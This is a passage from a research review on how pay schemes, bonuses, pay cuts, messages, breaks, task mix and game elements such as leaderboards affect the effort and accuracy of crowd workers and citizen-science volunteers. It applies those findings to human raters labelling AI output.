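Ho and colleagues found that higher pay can improve quality. They asked 1,000 people to find 20 spelling mistakes in an article for 50 cents. After accepting the job, some people learned that they would get another dollar however well they did. Those people found 1.3 more mistakes on average than people who got only the 50 cents.

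Ho and colleagues suspected that people were afraid of having their work rejected, which would cost them the payment and damage their approval record. A larger payment means more to lose. To test this, they told some participants that finding a single mistake would be enough to get paid. Among people working for 50 cents, those with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it. Among people also getting the extra dollar, they found 1.3 fewer.

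This could explain why earlier studies found no improvement. Ho and colleagues point out that some of those studies used easy tasks, and others gave instructions that may have shown people how much work was enough. A raise might therefore get more careful work from raters who are unsure what an AI company will accept, though clearer instructions might do the same for less money.

Nesta, a British innovation foundation, describes an experiment on labelling information about disasters in which higher pay didn't always produce more or better work, and even reduced accuracy. The researchers had planned to study how to keep raters engaged over a long period, but couldn't attract enough people.

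### What the payment is for

Mao and colleagues varied what people were paid for while keeping hourly earnings roughly equal. They borrowed their task from Planet Hunters, where volunteers mark brief dips in graphs of a star's brightness that could be caused by a passing planet. The researchers had added artificial dips to some graphs, so they knew the right answers. They randomly assigned 356 Mechanical Turk workers to be paid per mark, per graph or per minute.

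| Payment | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Marks that were correct | Dips found | Cost per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.97 cents per mark | 28 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% | 3.7 cents |
| 3.31 cents per graph | 21 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% | 3.3 cents |
| 8 cents per minute | 35 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 4.6 cents |
| None (volunteers) | up to 50 | 1.25 | 65.6% | 51.8% | 0 |

Participants paid for each mark made many more marks, and more of those marks were wrong. Some may have cheated, but it is also easy to see a dip in an ambiguous graph when there is a reason to look for one. Participants paid per graph worked fastest and missed the most dips. Those paid by the minute made the most accurate marks, but each graph cost about 40% more than it did with payment per graph. They were also inactive for 15% of the time, compared with 10% in the other groups.

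AI companies could see similar effects. Raters paid a fixed amount per comparison have a reason to hurry, and those paid for each error they report have a reason to report doubtful ones. Changing the payment method halfway through a project could change the labels even if the raters' hourly earnings, ability and opinions stayed the same.

The volunteers did about as well as the paid participants, unlike in the wetland project. They used a somewhat different website, and again the assignment wasn't random. But the result makes it unlikely that payment always worsens labels.

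Mason and Watts also found that people paid only after finishing a whole batch put in more effort than people paid for each task. Even small details of a payment scheme can therefore affect effort when the level of pay doesn't.

### Bonuses for accuracy

In their proofreading experiment, Ho and colleagues offered some people the extra dollar only if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other participants found. This worked about as well as giving everyone the dollar. It cost 97 cents per person instead of $1.50, because only about 47% of people earned the bonus.

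A follow-up experiment varied the target and the size of the bonus. Targets of 25% and 75% produced similar improvements, although the evidence for the 25% target was weaker. A target of 100% produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some people thought it was out of reach and gave up. A 5-cent bonus had little or no effect. Larger bonuses helped, but with diminishing returns.

The researchers then tried a dollar bonus on other kinds of work.

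| Task | Effect of the bonus | Did people who took longer do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling mistakes | About 1.3 more mistakes found, out of 20 | Yes, by 0.42 mistakes per extra minute |
| Telling whether two pictures are identical | More correct answers | Yes, by 0.17 answers per extra minute |
| Transcribing handwriting | No clear effect | No |
| Transcribing speech in heavy accents | No clear effect | No |

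Ho and colleagues concluded that bonuses improve quality only on tasks where extra effort improves it. People who transcribed handwriting were already 95.2% accurate without a bonus, so they had little room to improve. Accuracy in transcribing recordings was only 75.4%, but listening harder doesn't help much when a word is unintelligible. The researchers suggest that employers run a small trial at fixed pay before offering bonuses, to see whether people who take longer do better work.

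The trial costs little to run, but its results could be misleading. People who take longer may also be more conscientious or more skilled, in which case making everyone else slow down would help less than the results suggest. The rule is also based on only four tasks.

Extra effort might not improve preference ratings, since skimming didn't explain the disagreements between raters in de Langis and colleagues' study. Bonuses may therefore do little for close comparisons. They seem more promising for checking facts or running code, where a rater can find more errors by spending more time.

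### Why the same dollar can work or fail

Ho and colleagues use a simple model to explain their results. Suppose a person can choose how good their work will be, which the model calls its quality, $q$. They choose the quality that gives them the highest value of

$$U(q) = p \cdot P(\text{base} \mid q) + b \cdot P(\text{bonus} \mid q) - c(q)$$

where $p$ is the basic payment, $b$ is the bonus and $c(q)$ is the cost of the effort. The two probabilities are the person's own estimates of their chances of getting each payment. In the usual economic model, people know the rules for getting paid. Here they have to guess.

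Suppose a rater thinks careful work would raise their chance of acceptance from 80% to 95%, and their chance of earning an accuracy bonus from 30% to 60%. The extra effort bothers them as much as losing 20 cents would.

| Offer | Expected gain from careful work | Worth 20 cents of effort? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents if accepted | 7.5 cents | No |
| 50 cents if accepted, plus a 5-cent accuracy bonus | 9 cents | No |
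| $1.50 if accepted | 22.5 cents | Yes |
| $1.50 guaranteed | 0 cents | No |
| 50 cents if accepted, plus a $1 accuracy bonus | 37.5 cents | Yes |

These made-up numbers reproduce the main pattern in the proofreading experiment. The model can also represent crowding out. People who enjoy a task have a lower $c(q)$, and a bonus that spoiled their enjoyment would raise it. In the example, a 5-cent bonus adds only 1.5 cents to the expected gain, so it would do more harm than good if it raised $c(q)$ for careful work by even 2 cents.

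The model also fits Hata and colleagues' finding that a stricter acceptance threshold hardly changed raters' accuracy, because the raters had approval records to protect under either threshold.

### Bonuses without an answer key

All of Ho and colleagues' tasks had answers the researchers could check. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018) calls a question partially subjective if it has several acceptable answers and at least one wrong one. Many comparisons of chatbot answers fit this description. A rater can reasonably prefer either of two good summaries, but not one with an invented quotation. A company can pay a bonus for catching the invented quotation, but it has no correct answer to reward when both summaries are good.

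One alternative is to reward raters for matching other people's answers. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 financial, social and mixed schemes on Mechanical Turk. People were most accurate when their pay depended on how well they anticipated other raters' answers. Ho and colleagues note that a penalty for disagreeing also worked better than ordinary pay, while similar schemes that rewarded agreement or judged answers against a key made no clear difference.

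Those bonuses and penalties were worth only 3 cents on top of 30, so the experiment is weak evidence about larger ones. Some schemes could also have looked successful by luck, because so many were tested. Even if none of the 13 alternatives had any effect, there would be about an even chance that at least one would pass the usual significance test, unless the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. But the two successful schemes both involved other people's answers, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

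Paying raters for agreement is risky when their preferences differ. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A. Someone who prefers B will match a randomly chosen colleague 30% of the time by answering honestly and 70% of the time by choosing A. If everyone chooses the answer they think the majority prefers, agreement will be perfect, but the reward model will be trained on labels that all favour A, with no sign that 30% of raters prefer B.

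Christopher Harris's 2011 study, in which people judged how relevant CVs were, came closer to a judgment task. Ho and colleagues report that rewards for good performance made participants slower and more accurate. None of these experiments had people compare chatbot answers.

### Sudden changes in pay

A bonus can also affect raters after it ends. Yin and colleagues gave people two puzzles in a row, each with five differences to find between two pictures. Everyone earned one cent per puzzle, plus a bonus for finding all five. When both puzzles had the same bonus, its size (4, 8, 16 or 32 cents) made no clear difference.

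Changing the bonus between puzzles affected how well people did. Some people's bonus fell from 32 cents on the first puzzle to 4 cents on the second, while others had 4 cents for both. The scores of people whose bonus was cut fell by 0.62 differences relative to the others, even though both groups did the second puzzle for the same bonus. Raising the bonus from 4 cents to 32 improved scores by only 0.30. The researchers excluded people who couldn't say whether their bonus had changed, so the average effect on everyone was probably smaller. Still, a company that offers a generous bonus for a month could get worse work afterwards than if it had never offered one.

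Other people respond to a pay cut by quitting. In *Asymmetric labor-supply responses to wage changes*, Doerrenberg, Duncan and Löffler (2023) paid people on Mechanical Turk 15 cents for each of six short German texts they transcribed, then randomly assigned them to a raise to 18 cents, a cut to 12 cents or no change. The cut increased the share who quit immediately by 18 percentage points, while the raise reduced it by 8.5 points. Accuracy was about 97% in every group, so a manager who checked only accuracy would have missed the cut's main effect.

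Explaining a pay cut can affect whether workers accept it. In *Are Online Labor Markets Spot Markets for Tasks?*, Chen and Horton (2016) paid people 10 cents for each of three paragraphs they transcribed, then offered some of them a fourth for 3 cents. Without an explanation, 41% accepted, compared with 74% of those who could continue at 10 cents. Far more people accepted the lower rate when the researchers gave a reason that sounded fair. Telling people that the aim was to get the work done as cheaply as possible increased quitting, and may have led those who stayed to work less carefully.

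In another group, the researchers showed people the next paragraph with its new 3-cent price without asking if they wanted to continue. All 26 completed it, though some may have thought they had to finish it to get paid for the rest. The groups had only 17 to 26 people each, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

After a pay cut, raters on hourly pay can also stay and do less. Doerrenberg and colleagues cite a study by Sebastian Kube and colleagues in which students worked in a library for a set period. Students who were paid less than they expected did less work, while a raise had no effect. Doerrenberg and colleagues paid participants for each text in their own experiment, so slowing down would only have reduced participants' earnings further.

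These online experiments were also very short. Ho and colleagues' tasks took 8.8 minutes on average, and Mao and colleagues stopped everyone after an hour. People may respond to pay differently in longer jobs. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment in which people hired for three hours at $3 an hour worked better if they got a surprise raise to $4 than if they had been promised $4 from the start. Ho and colleagues found no such benefit from a surprise in their own, much shorter task.

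Evidence from ordinary jobs suggests that resentment over pay can last much longer than any of these experiments. Chen and Horton cite research on New Jersey police forces, which closed fewer cases for several months after losing pay disputes in arbitration. Airline pilots arrived late more often after large pay cuts. The increase was small and temporary, perhaps because many of the airlines were close to bankruptcy and the pilots could see why their pay had fallen.

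## Experiments on messages, breaks, feedback and task mix

Organisers of volunteer projects cannot use pay to keep people working, so they have tried other methods. Most of the trials took place on Zooniverse, and most focused more on how much work volunteers did than on how well they did it.

### Emails to volunteers who had left

In *Improving Productivity in Citizen Science through Controlled Intervention*, Segal, Simpson and colleagues emailed 847 people who had recently stopped contributing to one of 16 Zooniverse projects and compared them with 832 similar people who got no email. All had been active for less than ten days. The email thanked recipients, mentioned other projects they could try and reassured them that an occasional mistake wouldn't spoil the results, because several people classify each image. The researchers included the reassurance because 82% of the volunteers who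 answered an earlier survey had worried about making mistakes.

People who got the email were significantly more likely to come back. Those who did were active for only 1.5 days on average after returning, compared with 1.2 days for people who returned without an email, and the difference wasn't significant.

The trial can't show which part of the email worked. Some surveyed volunteers said they had forgotten about the project, so a one-line reminder might have worked as well.

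### Messages to people about to stop

In a later trial on Galaxy Zoo, described in *Intervention Strategies for Increasing Engagement in Crowdsourcing*, Segal, Gal and colleagues tried to reach volunteers before they left. They trained a model on 500,000 earlier classifications to estimate how likely a volunteer was to end a session within the next five minutes. The model used 16 measures of behaviour, including the length of the person's previous sessions, the time since the current one began and the typical pause between tasks. It predicted better for people who had visited often, which was a drawback because 67% of the site's volunteers had come only once.

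When the estimate passed 50%, one of three messages appeared on the screen for up to 15 seconds:

- a helpfulness message, which asked the volunteer not to stop yet and praised their contribution
- a community message, which mentioned the thousands of other participants and pointed to the discussion forum
- a reassurance message, which explained that volunteers needn't worry about being right

Other volunteers got the same messages at random times, and a control group got none. Each of the seven groups had about 567 people, and nobody saw more than one message per session.

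Only the helpfulness message made a clear difference, and only when the model chose when to show it. Volunteers who saw it then did 19.6% more classifications than those who saw it at a random time. Because three messages were tested, this result could be luck, but a second trial gave it some support. In that trial, volunteers saw the helpfulness message when their predicted risk of leaving reached 30%, 50% or 70%, and all three groups did more classifications than a group that saw no messages. The 50% threshold worked best, probably because a lower one spends the session's only message on people who would have stayed anyway, while a higher one misses many who are about to leave.

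The message didn't make volunteers stay longer, as no group averaged more time on the site than the control group's 871 seconds (about 15 minutes). Volunteers in the successful group worked faster, taking 26 seconds per task after the message, compared with 33.5 seconds in the control group. Practice may explain some of that gap, since the 26 seconds covers only the later part of a session.

Did the faster work get worse? Galaxy Zoo has no answer key, so Segal and colleagues compared each group's answers with all the answers volunteers had given about the same galaxies since 2012. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of proportions is from another:

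$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the group that chose answer $i$, and $q_i$ is the share of earlier volunteers who chose it. The groups did not differ significantly.

This test would detect careless clicking but could easily miss a slight loss of care. Suppose 80% of earlier volunteers called a galaxy spiral and 20% called it smooth. The divergence is 0.22 if a member of the group calls it spiral and 1.61 if they call it smooth. People who answer as earlier volunteers did average 0.50, and people who click at random average 0.92. Someone who clicks at random on one galaxy in ten averages 0.54, which is hard to tell from 0.50 when the divergence varies so much from one answer to the next.

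The paper also reports 3,377 volunteers in total, but its group sizes add up to 3,967. The discrepancy may be harmless, but it is another reason to treat the 19.6% as a rough figure.

An AI company that sent its raters similar messages might therefore get more labels per hour without getting anyone to stay longer, but those labels might be less accurate. Hata and colleagues' raters sped up without losing accuracy, but they were judging plain facts about photographs. A rater who hurries through two long chatbot answers may skip the paragraph that contains the mistake.

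### Letting software choose the message

Segal, Gal and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Interventions via Offline Policy Evaluation*, tried to improve on this by letting software choose among the three messages or show none. The software used records of the earlier random messages to estimate how many more classifications would follow each choice, given a volunteer's speed, time in the session, number of tasks and risk of leaving. It then chose the helpfulness message 56% of the time, the community message 32% and the reassurance message 12%.

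The paper reports 69% more contributions than with the 2016 method, but that figure is much less convincing than it looks. It leaves out everyone who received no message and, in the new method's group, volunteers who received only the helpfulness message. The software sometimes chose a different message because a volunteer was already productive and seemed unlikely to leave, so the comparison may have matched unusually keen volunteers against more typical ones. Comparing everyone assigned to each method would have avoided this problem.

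Some volunteers disliked being part of these experiments. Zooniverse had announced that it would test messages, a university ethics board had approved the 2016 study, and the messages let volunteers opt out of further ones. But when Zooniverse's *Galaxy Zoo Messaging Experiment* (2018) reported the results, almost three years after the first trial, one volunteer asked why the "lab rats" had waited so long for them. Another objected that the project was modifying volunteers' behaviour. These two comments don't show what thousands of other volunteers thought. Paid raters might have more reason to object, though, because a company that predicts who is about to quit could also use the prediction to decide whose contract to renew.

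### Telling volunteers they are first

Many Zooniverse volunteers like the idea of being the first to see something. To test this, Higgs Hunters, a project in which volunteers search pictures of particle collisions for signs of new particles, showed people a message when they were the first to see an image. *Guess what! You're the First to See this Event* (2016) reported that new volunteers who saw the message did more work.

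Someone who looks at 100 images is more likely to come across a new one, and so see the message, than someone who looks at five. The message could therefore appear to lengthen sessions even if it had no effect. To try to correct for this, Jackson (2019), in *Motivating Participation through Novelty Cues*, compared two weeks in which the message appeared with two weeks in which it didn't, because the website couldn't yet assign volunteers to groups at random.

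In the weeks with the message, volunteers classified 46.4 images per session on average. In the other weeks they classified 27.3. About 63% of sessions in the first period included a message. Jackson assumed that the rest would have gone the same way without the experiment, which amounts to attributing the whole difference to that 63%:

$$\frac{46.4 - 27.3}{0.63} \approx 30$$

By this estimate, the message added about 30 images to each session in which it appeared, an increase of 88%.

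The correction accounts for long sessions but not for other differences between the weeks. For example, volunteers might have been keener when new images arrived. In a second project, Asteroid Zoo, the weeks with the message began on the day the project opened, and the comparison weeks followed. Sauermann and Franzoni found that people who join in a project's first week do more than their share of the work, so we would expect a difference between those weeks even without the message.

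By 2017 Zooniverse could assign volunteers at random, and Jackson repeated the test on Gravity Spy, where volunteers sort the bursts of noise that disturb gravitational-wave detectors. Volunteers in the message group classified 51.0 images per session, compared with 55.3 in the control group, but the difference wasn't significant. A small benefit is still possible, but one as large as that reported for Higgs Hunters would very likely have shown up.

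Jackson suggests that the message had less effect because Gravity Spy also lets volunteers unlock new levels, a game-like reward that may have mattered more to them. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that the message never did much and the earlier results came from comparing different weeks.

### Different reasons to join

Gravity Spy had also experimented with its first invitation. Lee, Crowston and colleagues (2018), in *Appealing to different motivations in a message to recruit citizen scientists*, randomly divided 36,513 people on Zooniverse's mailing list into four groups of about 9,130. The groups' emails differed only in their first and last sentences, which appealed to different motives.

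| Appeal | Clicked the link | Classified an image | Came back for a second session | Total classifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help scientists | 429 | 223 | 98 | 53,321 |
| Contribute to science | 508 | 215 | 97 | 63,151 |
| Join a community | 490 | 176 | 73 | 30,844 |
| Learn about science | 529 | 194 | 70 | 38,140 |

The invitation to help scientists attracted the fewest clicks, but those who clicked were the most likely to start work. Lee and colleagues report this second difference as significant, but the comparison includes only people who clicked, and the emails influenced who clicked. If an email attracts many mildly curious people, a smaller share of its visitors will start work, even if it recruits just as many workers.

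A fairer comparison uses the share of all recipients of each email who contributed. That share was 2.4% in the group asked to help scientists and 1.9% in the group invited to join a community, with the other two in between. Differences this large among four groups would arise by chance about one time in 13.

The appeal to contribute to science produced about twice as many classifications as the appeal to join a community. Its total was higher than 98% of the totals the researchers got when they shuffled the volunteers into random groups. But most people did only about 50 classifications and a few did thousands, so a few very active volunteers could account for much of the gap. The typical amount of work per volunteer didn't differ significantly between the groups, and neither did the share who came back. This trial therefore offers no good evidence that the wording of an invitation affects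 whether volunteers stay, though it may affect who turns up.

### Telling people what the work is for

Lyons and Zhang (2019), in *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*, measured accuracy, which Lee and colleagues did not, and found that a message can raise quality while reducing quantity. They invited 3,300 randomly chosen Zooniverse volunteers to look at photographs of Kenyan grazing land and answer six questions about each, such as whether there were trees or animals. One version of the invitation and project page said the work would advance crowd science and machine learning. Another said it would save the researchers time and replace paid student assistants. A third gave neither explanation.

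Only 197 people took part, in roughly equal numbers for each version. People who got no explanation answered all six questions correctly for 35% of images, compared with 49% for people told about the outcome and 45% for people told about the labour saved. The second improvement wasn't statistically significant. Both groups classified fewer images than the group with no explanation, and the group told about the labour saved classified less than half as many. They spent about as long on the site, so they spent longer on each image.

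After the researchers weighted each person's output by its accuracy, the three groups no longer differed significantly, but this doesn't show that they were equivalent. Lyons and Zhang calculate that with 260 people per group and the same averages, the group given no explanation would have clearly outperformed the group told about the labour saved. An AI company might still prefer the smaller, more accurate set of labels, especially if it has only one rater per item and so can't correct mistakes by majority vote.

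The trial also doesn't show whether the explanations made people more careful or attracted more careful people. Among participants who answered the survey, those told about the labour saved reported spending less time on Zooniverse and were less likely to have worked in science. So the explanation may well have changed who took part. In that case, giving it to raters halfway through a project might have no effect.

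Paid raters also respond to the purpose of their work. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), Dana Chandler and Adam Kapelner hired about 2,500 people on Mechanical Turk to mark cells in medical images. They told one group that they were marking tumour cells to help medical researchers. A second group got no explanation. A third group also got no explanation and was told that the researchers would throw their work away.

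| Compared with no explanation | Participation | Quantity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told that the work helps medical research | Higher | Higher | No significant change |
| Told that the work will be discarded | No clear gain | No significant change | Lower |

People did more work when they were told it had a good purpose, and they were less careful when they were told it was pointless. The drop in care may have a practical explanation as well as a psychological one. People who hear that nobody will use their labels can reasonably guess that nobody will check them either, and raters in Ho and colleagues' experiments worked harder when they feared their work would be rejected.

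This matters to AI companies because they discard many labels, especially from the first weeks of a contract. A company that tells raters their first two weeks are only practice might get careless work while it is trying to learn how good they are. It could avoid this by telling them truthfully what it uses the practice labels for.

The experiment doesn't show how long a sense of purpose lasts. Raters on a short job hear about the tumour cells once and finish soon afterwards. A rater in the third month of comparing chatbot answers has heard the explanation many times and may also doubt the purpose. Some contractors think they are training their own replacements.

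The evidence for giving raters feedback on their own accuracy is no stronger than the evidence for other kinds of message. Hata and colleagues found that showing raters their scores made little difference, but the questions were so easy that raters had little to learn from a score. Feedback that explained a mistake on a difficult item might help more. It could also teach raters to copy the research team's taste, which would improve their scores on gold questions even if that taste was poor.

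### Breaks and diversions

In *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues added short breaks to long sequences of tasks on Mechanical Turk. With the breaks, significantly more people kept working in batches that took hours.

Breaks can improve retention but lower average accuracy, even if every rater benefits from them. This could happen if breaks persuade tired people to stay without fully restoring their attention. Suppose 60 raters would stay without breaks and work at 95% accuracy. Breaks raise their accuracy to 96% and keep another 40 raters, who would have left, working at 88%. Average accuracy then falls from 95% to 92.8%, and the company might abandon breaks that had helped everyone.

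The TOEFL study, whose results favoured shorter sessions, is better evidence on accuracy because its raters had to complete their shifts. But they could rest properly between sessions, and a minute's pause on a website may not have the same effect.

In *And Now for Something Completely Different*, Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues (2015) studied "micro-diversions" rather than breaks. The distinction matters because bored raters and tired raters may need different things. A comic strip, for example, could relieve boredom but give tired eyes more to read. To distinguish boredom from fatigue, a company could randomly give raters a blank pause, a diversion or neither, and place a few gold questions just before and just after. If accuracy recovers equally after the pause and the diversion, the raters probably needed rest, but if it recovers only after the diversion, boredom is the better explanation.

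### Blank images and rare targets

An organiser can also change the work itself. In the Zooniverse project Snapshot Serengeti, volunteers identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras in Tanzania. Most of the photographs have no animal in them, because wind-blown grass often sets the cameras off. Alex Bowyer and colleagues studied the project in 2015 and found that these blank images increased participation, so removing them to save volunteers' time may reduce it.

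One explanation is that blanks make the animals more exciting, since a lion is more of a surprise after ten pictures of grass than after ten pictures of lions. Blanks are also quick to classify, so they give volunteers an occasional rest from telling antelopes apart.

People are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools among pictures of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did. People who almost always answer "no" learn to do so quickly, and they need more convincing before they say "yes".

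Having several people check each image helps much less than one might expect. If five people each miss 7% of targets independently, a majority will miss the same target only 0.3% of the time. If each misses 30%, the majority will miss it 16% of the time. Raising the individual miss rate about fourfold therefore raises the majority's miss rate about 50-fold. A project can reduce the damage by accepting an animal when two of the five people report it, but this produces more false alarms.

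People rating AI output face the same problem when they check for rare but serious faults, such as an invented quotation or dangerous medical advice. As models improve, these faults become rarer, and raters may catch a smaller share of them even if they are no lazier or more tired. The drop in reported faults would then overstate the model's progress. Planting known faults could help measure how many faults raters miss and make faults common enough for raters to keep looking. However, if planted faults are frequent, the measured miss rate will be lower than in work without them.

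### When software takes the easy items

Laura Trouille, Chris Lintott and Lucy Fortson discussed a related conflict in a 2019 article on combining volunteers with machine learning. Software can classify many of the easy images, which lets a project finish sooner and saves people from work that a machine could do. But it can leave volunteers with only the hard or dull images, without the easy ones that help newcomers learn or the pleasant ones that everyone enjoys.

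AI feedback work can also lose its easy items without anyone deciding to remove them. Earlier models often produced one good answer and one bad one. When both answers come from a strong model, the rater may read two long, competent replies and struggle to find any reason to prefer either. A rater who spends all day on such pairs gets little sense of having done the job well, and may reasonably start to doubt that careful reading makes any difference.

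A company can make this worse by using a reward model to filter out pairs with an obvious winner. The filter saves money on each useful label, but it also removes the pairs that are easiest to use as gold questions. A task mix of mostly close calls may be bad for the model as well as the rater, as Metcalf and colleagues' results with low-agreement pairs suggest.

Putting some clear comparisons back would cost relatively little. Adding one for every four close pairs would increase the number of labels by 25%, and the company could also use the clear pairs to check attention and compare raters' accuracy from month to month. The Serengeti result suggests that they might keep people interested, but it comes from volunteers looking at wildlife. An obviously bad chatbot answer is less appealing than an empty savannah, and a paid rater might see it only as a quick item that pays the same as a slow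 one.

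## Studies of points, leaderboards and streaks

Organisers can also try to make dull work feel more like a game by adding points, badges, ranks, leaderboards or streaks, which is called *gamification*. Each of these rewards a particular behaviour, such as entering another label, beating a rival or turning up every day, and organisers can easily reward the wrong one.

### Points for every label

Mekler, Brühlmann and colleagues (2017), in *Towards understanding the effects of individual gamification elements on intrinsic motivation*, tested three common game elements separately. They showed 273 people 15 abstract paintings for five seconds each and asked them to type tags describing the emotions in each painting.

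The researchers randomly divided people into four groups. The first group just did the task, and the second earned 100 points per tag. People in the third group saw their points on a leaderboard with four invented rivals, who had scores of 1,000, 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000. People in the fourth group had no rivals but reached a new level at each of those scores. Afterwards, two judges rated how well the tags fitted the paintings, and participants answered a questionnaire about how interesting they found the task.

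| Group | Tags per person | Quality (1 to 3) | Interest (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No game elements | 54 | 1.44 | 4.8 |
| Points | 64 | 1.39 | 4.5 |
| Levels | 73 | 1.44 | 4.8 |
| Leaderboard | 76 | 1.42 | 4.8 |

All three game elements significantly increased the number of tags. Levels worked about as well as the leaderboard, so having a target may have mattered more than having rivals. Neither quality nor interest differed significantly between the groups, so there was no sign that the game elements crowded out interest, at least in a session of about 22 minutes.

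The leaderboard may have lowered quality without the experiment detecting it. Across all participants, those who wrote more tags tended to write worse ones. If writing more tags made them worse, the leaderboard group's 21 extra tags would have lowered its average quality by only about 0.07 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. The researchers also threw out nonsensical tags before judging quality, so the scores wouldn't show whether people had padded their totals with them. Padding is less likely given an earlier experiment by the same team, in which game elements reduced the share of nonsensical tags, according to Gamification Research's *Gamification Absolved?* (2014).

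More tags per painting are useful because a painting can suggest many emotions. But a rater who compares chatbot answers gives one verdict per pair, so if their hours are fixed, they can raise their score only by spending less time on each pair.

### Points for good solutions

A leaderboard can reward quality as well. In Quantum Moves, a game by physicists at Aarhus University in Denmark, players move a simulated atom to a new position and score points for doing it well and quickly. The game's leaderboard broke down shortly after the launch in April 2016, when news coverage was bringing in many players. *Leaderboard Effects on Player Performance in a Citizen Science Game* (Pedersen, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2017) uses the breakdown and the repairs to compare three groups of new players, each from a six-hour period on a different day.

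| Date | What players saw | New players | Returned after a break of at least 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Their own score only | 1,875 | 8.6% |
| 17 April | The top five players | 2,124 | 7.3% |
| 27 April | Their own rank and their nearest rivals | 554 | 5.6% |

The differences in return rates weren't statistically significant, although the gap between the first and last groups came close. Solution quality differed significantly on ten of the game's levels. The group that could see its nearest rivals generally did worst, even though designers often recommend this kind of leaderboard to avoid discouraging weaker players.

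That group is hard to compare with the others, though. It joined as the publicity was fading, and people who download a game on the day it makes the news may differ from those who find it two weeks later. The researchers counted everyone's return visits until 4 June, so the first group had 12 more days to come back, and it had a working leaderboard when it did.

The first two groups joined only two days apart, so comparing them is fairer. The top-five leaderboard didn't bring more players back. A somewhat larger share of its players reached any given level, but that difference wasn't significant either. A small benefit is possible, but there is little sign of a large one.

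### Becoming the captain

Old Weather asked volunteers to copy weather readings from the logbooks of old ships, initially British naval vessels from the First World War and the years after it. Volunteers started as cadets and could rise to lieutenant by transcribing more pages. The person who transcribed the most pages from a ship's log became its captain (Zooniverse, 2013).

Kathy Wendolkowski, a volunteer from Maryland, spent two to three hours a day on the project. She told Scientific American's *Volunteers Plug Holes in the Climate Record* that she had picked an obscure minesweeper, HMS Foxglove, hoping others would choose the big battleships. She became its captain, then lost the position to another volunteer despite completing almost 5,000 entries. She was 92nd in the overall ranking and wanted to climb higher, but she also kept coming back to read about the crew's cricket matches and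 trips to the cinema.

Other volunteers disliked the ranks. Alexandra Eveleigh and colleagues surveyed Old Weather volunteers and then interviewed some of them for a 2013 paper. Marshall, Lintott and Fletcher (2015) report in *Ideas for Citizen Science in Astronomy* that some were discouraged because they couldn't match the top scores. Some also worried that ranking by number of pages would reward careless work.

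These interviews are good evidence that a ranking can please some people and put off others. They don't show how many people it affected in each way, and volunteers who quit in frustration were probably less likely to answer a survey. The interviews also couldn't confirm the fear about data quality, because they didn't show whether ambitious cadets made more careless errors. Three people transcribed each page, which would have caught many of those errors.

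In an early experiment, Galaxy Zoo gave classifiers a score. Marshall and colleagues say that poor classifiers then lost their motivation, but the best ones also left, presumably because they had reached a top score and had nothing further to aim for.

A project's average accuracy can rise when it loses both its most and least accurate raters. Suppose a third of the labels come from raters who are right 98% of the time, a third from raters at 90% and a third from raters at 70%. If the first and last groups leave, average accuracy rises from 86% to 90%, but the project has lost its best raters, whom it most needs for difficult items.

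### Late arrivals and paid raters

A ranking by total output is especially discouraging for people who join late. Suppose the leading rater on a long contract does 100 comparisons a day, and a new rater joins after 60 working days. Even at 120 a day, the newcomer will need 300 working days to catch up, and the contract will probably have ended by then. Pedersen and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which leaderboards worked best over short periods, while people still had a chance of reaching the top. One of them, by Panos Ipeirotis and Evgeniy Gabrilovich, recruited unpaid people through online advertisements, so it is only indirect evidence about raters who need the income.

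Resetting a leaderboard every week removes the head start from earlier weeks, but people who can work more hours still have an advantage, so a part-time rater would still finish near the bottom every week.

Game elements have sometimes improved paid work. In 2015 Oluwaseyi Feyisetan and colleagues compared an ordinary image-labelling job on the crowd work platform CrowdFlower with a version that included several game elements. The game version produced more accurate labels at a lower cost, but because it combined several elements, the experiment can't show whether a leaderboard alone would have helped. The gain in accuracy differs from the results Pedersen and colleagues reviewed, mostly from outside paid crowd work, where leaderboards that rewarded quantity increased output but had mixed effects on quality.

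The difference may come partly from the feedback people received. Mekler and colleagues' participants never learned whether a tag was any good, so they could only try to produce more. Raters in a game that shows them their mistakes can also try to be more accurate. Such feedback is much easier to provide for photographs with known contents than for a choice between two reasonable chatbot answers.

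### Short contests

EyeWire, a game in which players trace nerve cells through images of a mouse's retina, added contests because its organisers felt that a leaderboard alone wasn't enough fun. Reeves, West and Simperl (2018) studied a year of these contests in *A Game Without Competition is Hardly a Game*. Of the 10,296 people who played that year, only 494, or 4.8%, scored in any of the 143 contests.

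Even so, players completed more work on contest days. Each completed section of a nerve cell is called a cube.

| Kind of day | Active players | Cubes completed |
|---|---|---|
| No contest | 139 | 3,504 |
| Small contest between teams | 153 | 4,429 |
| Small marathon, in which everyone works to finish one cell within 24 hours | 147 | 6,301 |

The marathon produced the most work, and its players cooperated to reach a shared goal. An AI company could use this approach without ranking its raters, for instance by setting a target for the whole team.

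More people who weren't competing also took part on contest days, and they did more work too. Reeves and colleagues suggest that excitement in the game's chat may have drawn them in. But the organisers also sent emails before the larger contests, and a reminder alone might have had some effect. The organisers chose the dates, so contest days may also have differed from other days in other ways.

The increases lasted only as long as the contests, so contests are more suitable for meeting a deadline than for keeping raters interested over several months. Reeves and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, because most of EyeWire's images have no answer key. One kind of contest required players to be more than 80% accurate, but it attracted only 13 players on average.

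### Working to keep a streak

A *streak* rewards people for working on consecutive days. GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together, used to show the lengths of each person's current and longest streaks on their profile. It removed both counters without warning in May 2016.

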